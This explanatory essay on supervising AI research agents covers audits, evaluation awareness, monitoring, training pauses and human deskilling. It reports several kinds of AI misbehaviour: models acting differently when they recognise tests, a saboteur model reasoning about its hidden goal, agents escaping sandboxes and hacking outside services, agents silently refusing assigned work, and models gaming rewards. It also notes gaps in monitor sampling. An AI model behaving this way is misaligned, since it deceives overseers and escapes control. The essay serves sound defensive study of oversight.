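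The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to make better use of the same tools. The success rates are therefore a poor guide to what the best auditing agents can do at the end of 2026. People built the tools, decided which transcripts to read closely, and judged whether an explanation fitted the evidence, and this work may change more slowly. Anthropic has handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that the tool doesn't depend on any AI company.

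### Stress tests

The simplest stress tests use unfamiliar inputs. For the training program, these might be an empty document or text in an alphabet it has never handled. For a model, they are situations its training probably did not cover. In January 2026, Petri's standard set grew by 70 scenarios, to 181. The additions include agents that collude with one another, professional duties that conflict with ethics, and private information that could clear someone of blame.

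Any fixed set of scenarios favours the problems its designers had in mind. In AuditBench, agents that could read transcripts from Petri's older scenarios recognised a model's habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 41 of 64 attempts, while agents that could only chat with the model did so in 17. But the agents with transcripts recognised a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 attempts, compared with 60 for the chat-only agents. Reading the transcripts led them away from questions they would otherwise have asked.

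Long runs expose rare faults and slow changes. If the new data loader fails on average once in 10,000 batches, a one-hour trial of 2,000 batches has an 18% chance of showing the failure. A full run of 200,000 batches will probably show it about 20 times. Models can also change as a conversation goes on. Besides the increasingly enthusiastic model, AuditBench contains one that becomes more and more defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects. A tester who starts a new conversation after each question would probably miss both changes.

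The engineer could give an agent conflicting instructions to see which requirement it abandons. For example, the engineer could tell it to bring training below 40 hours and to train on every batch exactly once, knowing that it can't do both without cheating. The agent should report the conflict. If it quietly drops batches instead, it would probably do the same in real work whenever a deadline was tight.

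The outcome alone can be misleading in such tests. In Treutlein and colleagues' audit, a supposed employee claimed emergency authority to release a model without approval. One of the saboteur models looked up the authority, found that it didn't exist and refused. This was the correct decision, and a tester who recorded only the refusal would have counted it as a pass. But in its reasoning, the model referred to its hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic, and considered whether the request was a test and whether refusing would earn it more freedom later.

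### When a model recognises the test

A test is evidence about real use only if the model behaves much the same way in both. If a model behaves better because it recognises a test, auditors can't tell from a pass whether it is reliable in general or only when tested.

Suppose one model in ten would misbehave in real use, and an audit catches 90% of those models and never wrongly flags the others. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance of misbehaving in real use. If half of the misbehaving models detect the audit and behave well throughout it, the audit catches only 45% of them, and the chance rises to almost 6%. If all of them do this, the chance stays at 10%, the same as without an audit.

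Models often recognize that they are being tested, and this is becoming more common. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2, in which readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts. The figures for three earlier Claude models were between 32% and 36%. According to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026), Chinese models went from almost no recognition to nearly the level of American models within months. Anthropic found in June that its Mythos 5 model didn't always put such awareness into words, so searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about tests is not enough to detect it.

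It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, and cheema complains that Anthropic reports neither the size nor the direction of the effect. The studies reviewed in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) disagree. In one, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. In another, it had at most a small effect on the answers of open models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports experiments on 37 open models and argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the testers measured, since telling a test from real use is different from acting on that knowledge.

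In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it, but in 7% when an added sentence described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

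OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide what to do. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests than in comparable situations in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged what a test was about. Telling an agent that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it what the test measured improved its results substantially, and telling it a false purpose for the test made them substantially worse.

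The two findings may be consistent, because the sentence peralice added also hinted at what the benchmark measured. If a model's belief about the purpose of a test matters more than its belief that it is being tested, auditors can't correct their results with a fixed adjustment, because the same test might make one model look safer than it is and another less safe.

More realistic tests reduce the problem. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote its scenarios and added a check that makes the auditing model revise any implausible message before sending it. Together, these changes cut the rate at which Claude models recognized the tests by a median of 47.3%. The company counted only recognition that the models put into words, and it doesn't know how much unspoken recognition fell. Some models also took less initiative in the new scenarios, apparently because they overlooked the less obvious temptations.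 A lower rate of misconduct can therefore mean that the model didn't notice the opportunity.

In later work, Anthropic gave the auditing model real instructions, tools and code from actual use. Another model, acting as judge, then mistook the audit for real use in 32.8% of comparisons on tasks that tempt a model to cheat, up from 4.6%. A perfect imitation would fool the judge about half the time. In high-stakes scenarios, the task itself reveals that it is a test, even in realistic surroundings. The AI Security Institute takes this difficulty into account when it looks for sabotage of safety research. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company.

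Hsu and Arnesen compare test results with decisions that the same models make in real use, so the tests don't have to be perfectly disguised as real use. OpenAI has begun to track the difference between the two. This approach works for situations that occur often enough in real use to measure. It helps much less with rare and dangerous situations, which are often the reason for testing.

### Planting known faults

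One way to estimate what share of faults a checking process catches is to plant a known number of them. For example, someone outside the checking team adds 20 faults to a copy of the code and keeps a list. If the checkers find 15 of the 20, they seem to catch three-quarters of faults. If they also find 12 real faults, there are probably about 16 in total (12 ÷ 0.75), with about 4 still to be found.

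The result is imprecise because finding 15 out of 20 planted faults is compatible with a true detection rate of anywhere from about 50% to 90%, which would leave between one and twelve real faults. The planted faults may also be easier to find than the real ones. If the checkers notice only 40% of the real faults, because most of these break unwritten requirements, there are 30 real faults and 18 remain.

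Chan and colleagues propose planting faults to test a company's whole oversight system. In a sealed-off copy of the research environment, a model instructed to undermine the work would try, for example, to sabotage an experiment or manipulate a test result. For each kind of task, the company would record the share of these attempts that its reviewers and monitors caught. This wouldn't measure how often a model would attempt such things unprompted, and a sealed-off copy is less realistic than the original. Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility as low to moderate, mainly because the copy must closely resemble the company's real systems.

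The exercises with hidden objectives and saboteurs apply the same idea to models, and they have the same weakness. In AuditBench, success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that behaviours planted by deliberate, narrow training may leave clearer traces than those that emerge by accident over a whole training process. Trust in an audit therefore requires more than a high detection rate for planted behaviours.

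### Estimating how many faults remain

Two auditors can estimate the number of remaining faults without planting any. Suppose they examine the same code separately. One finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second auditor found 10 of the first auditor's 20, so she seems to find about half of all faults. If her 15 are half of the total, there are about 30:

total faults ≈ 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

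Together they know of 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 faults, so about 5 remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

The calculation assumes that the auditors work independently, so that the second is no more likely to find a fault the first has found than one the first has missed. Auditors who think alike find many of the same faults and miss many of the same ones, and the larger overlap makes the estimate too low. The table shows how many faults would really exist if the two lists were unchanged but the auditors' successes were correlated.

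| Correlation between the auditors | Faults that exist | Faults known | Faults left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| 0.26 | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| 0.36 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

Gorbett and colleagues measured these correlations between and within model families, and the values for auditing code could be higher or lower. In the row with 40 faults, independent auditors with the same success rates would have about 7.5 faults in common. These two have 10 in common, so the formula underestimates the total as 30. The auditors could not detect this error from their two lists.

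Auditors can resemble each other because they use the same model or checklist, and *Human-Guided Agentic Research* warns that agents can reach the same wrong conclusion from a shared false premise. Some faults are easier for anyone to see, which also makes the estimate too low. The estimate is instead too high if the auditors divide the work, with one concentrating on data handling and the other on the training code. If their lists had only 5 faults in common, the formula would give a total of 60.

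Chance adds further uncertainty. Even with fully independent auditors, lists this short are compatible with anything from no remaining faults to about a dozen.

A high estimate is therefore a good reason to keep looking, but a low estimate from two similar auditors is weak evidence that the work is finished. Planting faults is one way to check a low estimate. If the auditors together miss half of the planted faults, the 25 real faults they found suggest a total closer to 50 than to 30.

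## Supervising agents at work and deciding when to stop

Agents keep acting after an audit ends, often in situations the auditors did not test. During security tests in 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release auditing had not revealed misalignment this severe. Someone therefore has to supervise agents while they work. Before the engineer leaves the training-program agents running overnight, she has to decide what they may do without asking, which events need a person's attention, who may halt the run, and what that person must see before it restarts.

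### What agents may do without asking

Supervisors can have the agent ask before every action. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), an article by the software vendor Unless, cites results Anthropic published about its own coding agent, including a trial with 1,053 paid testers. Users approved 97% of permission requests. Human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89%.

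Out of 1,000 dangerous commands, people would let 864 through and the automated check would let through 110. If the two made their mistakes independently, 95 would get past both, so adding human approval would stop only 15 more than the automated check alone. Paid testers may be less careful than an engineer whose own work is at risk, but anyone who sees hundreds of harmless requests a day will be tempted to stop reading them.

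Unless recommends boundaries that someone sets in advance and the system enforces, with a record of what happens inside them. For the training program, they might look like this:

| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Edit a private copy of the training code and run one-hour trials | Allowed and recorded |
| Use more processors than the night's allotment | The agent asks and waits |
| Start a full 100-hour run | A named person approves |
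| Edit the evaluator, switch off monitoring or connect to the internet | The system blocks it and alerts a person |

The engineer now has to answer only a few requests, so she can give each one proper attention.

The wording of a boundary also matters. In the incidents that Anthropic reported on July 30, an outside partner had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models may have explained away evidence that the systems they reached were real. The company now asks its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The new wording still applies if someone configures the environment wrongly, which would make the old wording false and leave the agent without a rule.

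Anthropic also asks partners to confirm that a task is possible before giving it to an agent, because agents often look for ways around impossible tasks. Before the tests begin, the partner should have the model try to escape its sandbox (the closed environment it runs in) while people watch closely and the model has no internet connection.

### Anthropic's monitoring as a staffing problem

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes blocking interventions, which stop an action before it takes effect, from asynchronous monitoring, which examines the record afterwards.

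Figures attributed to Anthropic for August include over a billion agent decisions. Automatic controls blocked about 21,000 of them, or one in 47,000. Monitoring software flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 went to people. The table shows how many full-time staff it would take to check each group, assuming the billion decisions cover one month and a person needs ten seconds per decision, five minutes per block and half an hour per transcript.

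| What people check | Number | Hours of work | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 1 billion a month | 2.8 million a month | About 16,000 |
| Every automatic block | 21,000 a month | 1,750 a month | About 10 |
| Every flagged transcript | 100,000 a week | 50,000 a week | 1,250 |
| The transcripts that reach people now | 50 a week | 25 a week | Less than 1 |

A large AI company could easily afford to have people review every block. But reading every flagged transcript would take more than a thousand people, so a second program removes probable false alarms and passes on about one transcript in 2,000.

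Most of the transcripts a monitor flags may well be false alarms. Suppose agents produce 10 million transcripts a week and 100 of them contain serious misconduct. A monitor that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag about 100,000 transcripts, of which 90 are real cases. If people have time to review only 50 transcripts a week, even a perfect second filter would leave 40 of those 90 cases unreviewed.

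Some actions never reach the more thorough monitor at all. In August, a Claude model examined about 25% of the consequential commands that agents issued through common coding tools, together with the instructions behind them. For other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use, the share was about 0.2%. If the system picks commands independently, the chance that it examines at least one harmful command is:

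| Share of commands examined | One harmful command | Ten harmful commands |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 94% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% |

Sampling at 25% is therefore a reasonable defence against an agent that misbehaves repeatedly, but a weak one against a single harmful act. A cheaper monitor checked all the output of agents that reasoned at length in the common tools, but was not given the instructions that prompted that output. It would detect an agent that wrote about evading a rule, but might miss one that quietly did something its instructions forbade.

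### What 50 transcripts can reveal

A single transcript is enough to prove that an agent did something nobody expected, and to show how. People can also use the 50 cases to check whether the filter works. If 45 are false alarms, either the filter is poor or little is going wrong that week. If nearly all 50 are serious, many more serious cases probably fall just below the cut-off.

People can't use the flagged transcripts to estimate how often agents misbehave, because the filter picked them for looking suspicious. Even a random sample of 50 from the 100,000 would leave a wide range. If people found nothing serious in the sample, the true share could still be almost 6%, or about 5,800 transcripts a week. If they found five serious cases, the weekly total could be anywhere from about 3,000 to 22,000. As with code changes, a random sample this small would almost certainly miss rare misconduct,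 so the filter is better for finding it, provided the filter can detect it.

One improvement would be for people to read 40 transcripts from the filter each week and 10 chosen at random from those it discarded. After a year, they would have read 520 discarded transcripts. If none were serious, they could be fairly confident that the filter was missing fewer than 600 serious cases a week. Because that is still a large number, the engineer should also plant some known serious cases and check whether they reach a person.

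None of this helps with work that the monitors don't cover. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The earliest of its incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. The letter adds that Anthropic began searching its evaluation transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the search identified four evaluations, all built by the same outside partner, in which models had reached the open internet. Anthropic could find the incidents months later because it had complete records, but only once someone knew what to look for.

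### What calls for a person's attention

OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring after its own incident in July. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a system with several stages. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to slower, more capable automated investigators, which check the agent's actions and reasoning for signs of data theft, destructive behaviour, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. The system uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors, so a company with 1,000 processors running agents would need about 200 more to monitor them.

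These alarms respond to what an agent does, but supervisors also need to know when an agent fails to do its work. A news report published on the trading platform Webull describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude agents refused parts of an assigned task and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later. In the training-program example, an agent that declined to test half of the proposed changes would not break any rule about processors or the evaluator, so the engineer would need a separate alert for missing results.

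Oversight can also fail when people dismiss a correct warning. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about training environments as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use for longer. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Having reviewers write down a reason for each dismissal would also help, because a second person could then check a random sample.

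### When agents supervise one another

Agents far outnumber the people watching them, so a company might hope that agents in a team will catch one another's mistakes. But a team could also be less careful than a single agent if responsibility is spread so widely that no agent checks properly.

The engineer could reduce this risk by making one agent responsible for checking that every batch goes through training, because if every agent is told to "watch for problems", each can assume that another is doing it. But the checking agent is still an AI model and may share the other agents' blind spots.

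Agents can also learn misconduct from one another. In Anthropic's April project, the agents shared findings and code, so tricks for raising the score could spread among them.

Even recording a cheat as rejected might spread it if all the agents read the log. Other agents can learn the trick from an entry such as "rejected: skips every fifth batch", even though the entry also warns them against it. It may be safer to keep rejected cheats out of the shared log and to restart any agent that has seen one, withholding its earlier notes, but this would need testing. At the very least, a supervisor who catches one agent cheating should check every agent that shared its records before letting the run continue.

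### Who may stop a run

The researcher who owns a run knows it best, but also has the most to lose if it stops. OpenAI's rule for the most serious alerts limits this conflict of interest. The system pages the safety, security and research teams together, and if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The burden of proof therefore falls on those who want the run to continue.

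A simple calculation shows why this can be sensible even if most alerts are false. Suppose a pause costs $50,000 in idle processors and delay, and a real breach that continues would cost $5 million. Pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds:

$50,000 ÷ $5,000,000 = 1%

If one alert in 20 is real, pausing for all 20 costs $1 million and prevents $5 million of damage, even though 19 of the pauses were unnecessary. But staff see the 19 unnecessary pauses and rarely see the damage that the other one prevented. If an organisation blames people for false alarms, they will soon pause less often than these figures justify.

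The rule is also slow compared with an agent. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and the teams then have another 30 minutes to decide. An agent that acts every ten seconds can take 360 actions in that hour. Actions that can do immediate, lasting damage therefore need to be blocked automatically. Anthropic built a system to do this for its evaluations in August. When its classifier detects unexpected internet access or an attempt to escape the test environment, the system blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

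### OpenAI's pause in July 2026

In an earlier, smaller project, OpenAI paused access to a model trained for long tasks after staff saw new kinds of failure in limited internal use that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company used those failures to write new tests and improve its monitoring, as *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes.

The larger pause came after models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, as Forlini reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI responded in several steps and never stopped all research.

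| Date | What OpenAI stopped or restricted | What continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|
| From July 20 | The service that runs code during training, and the use of its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | The same service under tighter restrictions, then individual projects after a check of each |
| Two weeks in the same period | Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on scored tasks, for the latest models intended for release | Other research, and runs that tested the new safeguards |
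| From August 7 | Work on Astra, a model then unreleased, outside high-security environments | Astra work that met the new requirements, and work on other models |
| Still on hold on August 18 | The largest planned reinforcement learning run, and many Astra projects | Smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and test the safeguards |

The August restrictions had a different cause. OpenAI had found preliminary evidence that Astra might have "critical" cyberattack ability, the level at which the company's safety framework requires the strictest safeguards.

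In the week after August 7, the processors allotted to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, while the allotment to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the decrease. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total. Of every 1,000 processors:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
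| Astra-class models | 255 | 104 | −151 |
| Other models | 745 | 873 | +128 |
| Total | 1,000 | 977 | −23 |

The restriction cut work on Astra by more than half but total computing by only about 2%. One week of data can't prove that staff moved the processors because of the restriction, but researchers at the company also described finding other uses for them. OpenAI concludes that when new controls limit one use of computing power, it will naturally shift to other research.

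Whether this counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the pause. If the aim was to keep a dangerous model out of poorly protected environments, the move to other models did no harm. If the aim was to give safety researchers time to catch up with the company's overall progress, the pause gained them much less time, because research on the other models sped up. A company that wants a general slowdown has to limit the total computing it uses for research, or commit the freed processors to safety work in advance.

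This also matters to outsiders who want to check a pause. Wheatley reports that Anthropic regards computing power as one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. But an inspector who checked only OpenAI's total that week would have seen almost no change. To confirm the restriction, the inspector would have needed the figures for each class of model.

### Conditions for restarting

Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic became the second of the leading laboratories to disclose a training pause of this kind, which lasted several weeks. Both companies set separate conditions for resuming each type of work instead of one date for everything. Anthropic restarted its internal security evaluations after installing the blocking classifier, searching recent transcripts for escapes and moving high-risk tests to stronger isolation. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but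 some high-risk environments still needed human review and others needed a better version of the classifier.

If a model loses points in training whenever a classifier flags it, the model may learn to evade detection rather than stop doing what is forbidden. Anthropic says it modified the version of its classifier used in training to avoid rewarding evasion.

An earlier pause at Anthropic shows how many problems a strict restart condition can uncover. By spring 2026, the company was producing training environments faster than its systems could check them, and every flagged environment needed a human decision. In April, it froze all changes to production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities for reward hacking, and required each repaired environment to pass a new review before returning to training.

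Sometimes repairing a training environment is not enough, because the model has already learned from its flaws. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was adding remarks for an imaginary reviewer and too many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company went back to a copy of the model from three days earlier and changed the environments before resuming training.

The engineer could combine these steps if an agent edits her evaluator overnight. She would find out how it got access, close the gap, and have an agent attempt the same edit to check that the block works. She would then return to the last version of the program accepted before the edit, because any later version may have been accepted on a false score. Someone other than the person who wants the results by Friday should decide whether these conditions have been met.

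### Thresholds that turn a measurement into a decision

The decisions above concern single runs. A company also needs to decide when AI R&D automation as a whole calls for stronger safeguards. A threshold has to specify what to measure, what level counts as crossing it, how certain the result must be, and what happens once it is crossed.

Anthropic has such a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for handling severe risks. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the two conditions in the version that took effect in July:

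- The company observes or expects overall progress in AI capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
- The cause is plausibly the automation of AI R&D, and not growth in computing power or other inputs.

Suppose capabilities used to improve by at most 10 points a year on some scale and now improve by 20. That meets the first condition, but if the company also tripled its computing power over the year, someone still has to estimate how much of the increase would have happened anyway. People could also dispute the baseline. If the best earlier rate was actually 12 points a year, the company would need 24 to meet the first condition.

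Uncertainty also makes the decision harder. Suppose the best estimate is that progress has become 1.8 times as fast, with a standard error of 0.4. There is then roughly a 30% chance that the true figure is 2 or more. A company that acts only when it is 95% confident that the pace has at least doubled would wait for an estimate of about 2.7. A company that acts unless it is 95% confident that the pace has not doubled would act at about 1.3. Between these values, the two companies would make opposite decisions from the same data.

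A disagreement of this sort arose over Anthropic's August report, which judged that the company's research was not yet twice as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. These findings are compatible because METR describes the threshold as an early warning, which is useful only if it comes before the danger. Anthropic later said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR later found that progress had roughly doubled. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its investigation, reads that finding as a sign that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

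OpenAI handled the uncertainty differently with Astra, restricting the model on preliminary evidence that it might have reached the critical level in cyberattack. This is easier to do for one model than for a company's whole research programme, because researchers can keep working with other models.

A threshold can also depend on how a company arranges the work. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, has begun a project on recursive self-improvement. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to distinguish it from routine AI development and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. For the training-program agents, such a rule might require outside review as soon as they can change their own evaluator or start a full training run without approval. An inspector could check either condition in the permission settings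 without estimating the speed of progress. However, a company could stay below the threshold by having a person approve everything and still progress very fast.

### Who judges whether a company has crossed the line

A company that declares its own threshold crossed may have to accept burdens and delays that its competitors avoid. It also chooses the measure, collects the data and can rewrite the rule. Anthropic issued three new versions of its policy between April 29 and July 8, 2026, and the August report lists an updated threshold for AI R&D among the changes since the previous report. An update doesn't necessarily weaken a policy, and a company should be able to correct a rule that turns out to measure the wrong thing. But in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects that companies relax rules too readily when an event is about to trigger them. The original idea was to agree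 in advance on what to do if something happened, and he wants companies to make some real sacrifices to keep to that, even when a rule has come to look foolish. He does think that Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions about what to release seem good so far.

The companies mainly respond by letting outsiders check. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff would get access similar to employees' and would publish their assessments. Anthropic also says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. OpenAI goes further in one respect, arguing that the law or another binding rule should require companies to publicly track their progress towards RSI.

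METR's November review is good evidence for this reply, because METR used its access to question Anthropic's judgement on the threshold at issue, and Anthropic let it publish that conclusion. Earlier arrangements were weaker. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

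Better access answers only part of the objection. METR notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from its broader assessment was open to several interpretations, so outsiders would want to see it before siding with either party. More importantly, METR can say publicly that a threshold may have been crossed, but Anthropic still decides whether to act. An evaluator with no power to halt a run can embarrass a company that ignores its own rule. Preventing the company from ignoring it would take a regulator, or a contract that gives someone outside the company the right to halt the run.

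## Keeping people able to oversee

The right to halt a run is useful only to people who can tell when something is wrong with it. Most people who now check agents' work learned to do so by writing training code, running experiments and finding out why they failed. Agents have taken over much of that work, so their supervisors get less practice at it and newcomers may never get any.

### The difficulty Bainbridge described

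In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to a human operator, who has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it isn't working.

Taking over becomes harder because skills fade without use. Operators learn how a plant works by acting on it and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. A fault that needs a person is also likely to be unusual, so operators need more skill than average when they are out of practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills.

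In vigilance experiments, even highly motivated people could pay attention to a display for no more than about half an hour when almost nothing happened on it. Alarms can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when an alarm stops working. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is in a poor position to check those decisions, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

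Some of this applies less to AI research, because a pilot may have seconds to react, while an engineer can usually pause a run and spend a day reading the code. The argument about generations applies almost unchanged. Anthropic expects people to stop writing code entirely once Claude's code is as good as theirs, and to review it instead. In June it judged Claude's code to be roughly equal to theirs. Today's reviewers spent years writing code first, but their successors may not have.

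Losing a skill can also be harmless. Few programmers can read the machine instructions that a compiler produces from their code, and few need to, because compilers rarely make mistakes. Agents make many more, and they sometimes pass a test without doing what its author wanted. Until that changes, someone has to be able to read the code they write.

### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny, can affect even reviewers whose skills are intact. The British Society of Echocardiography warns in *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography* that clinicians who see AI output as authoritative may overlook its errors. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites evidence of clinicians abandoning correct judgements after an AI system gave them wrong advice.

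Suppose an automated reviewer checks 100 faulty changes, flags 55 and approves 45. An engineer who read those 45 with an open mind would find the fault in 60% of them, or 27, and miss 18. If the approval makes her read less carefully and she finds only 20%, or 9, she misses 36, twice as many, although she knows as much as before.

She could guard against this by writing down her own verdict before she sees the automated one. She would then have to read every change in full, including those the automated reviewer would have flagged anyway, so a team would probably have time to do this only for its riskiest changes.

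### What programmers learn when AI helps

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes for two tasks, and half had access to a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

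Scores within the AI group varied greatly with how people used the assistant:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
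| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach. Those who asked for explanations may simply have been more interested in learning.

More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, and the group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. This makes the result relevant to senior AI engineers, who also have to learn unfamiliar tools. But the quiz came straight after a single short session, so it can't show how much people would remember a month later, or whether the lower scorers would miss more faults in a real review. It also measured how well people learned something new, not whether they lost an old skill. The assistant was GPT-4o, which answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin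 expect people to learn even less with agents, because people using agents no longer have to think about what to ask.

### Whether experts lose skills they already have

The best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark suspicious spots on the screen. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and The Hospitalist reports that the researchers had expected experienced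 doctors to be less affected.

If the patients were otherwise alike, the doctors missed adenomas in an extra 60 of every 1,000. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, doubts that they were alike. The two groups differed in sex and sedation use, for example, and statistical adjustment may not have removed every such difference. The study also did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed.

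A newer trial found no loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
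| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors performed about as well after the AI was removed as before they had it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial, describes a three-year study at one centre that also found no decline, though its team included developers of the AI system.

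The Norwegian trial is the better designed of the two, because the researchers planned it in advance and followed the doctors for longer. But it is not precise enough to rule out the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the figures are compatible with anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. The trial also left out the smallest growths, which may be where the Polish doctors got worse.

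Even a firm finding that doctors lose no skill when they use AI would only partly reassure us about AI research. A doctor using AI still steers the camera and looks at every image, and so keeps practising most of the job. An engineer who hands over a whole experiment practises much less of it, though she has more time and better tools than a doctor for finding faults. Current evidence gives good reason to expect that people learn less when AI does the work, but it is uncertain how quickly experts forget what they know.

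### What staff say

Some of the staff in Anthropic's 2025 survey and interviews worried about losing the skills they needed to check Claude's work. An employee in the company's June 2026 report lost track of their own work on days when everything broke, which resembles a problem Bainbridge described in plant operators. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who steps in only when the plant fails doesn't have that understanding. Anthropic selected the remarks in the June 2026 report from internal discussions, so they can't show how common such experiences are.

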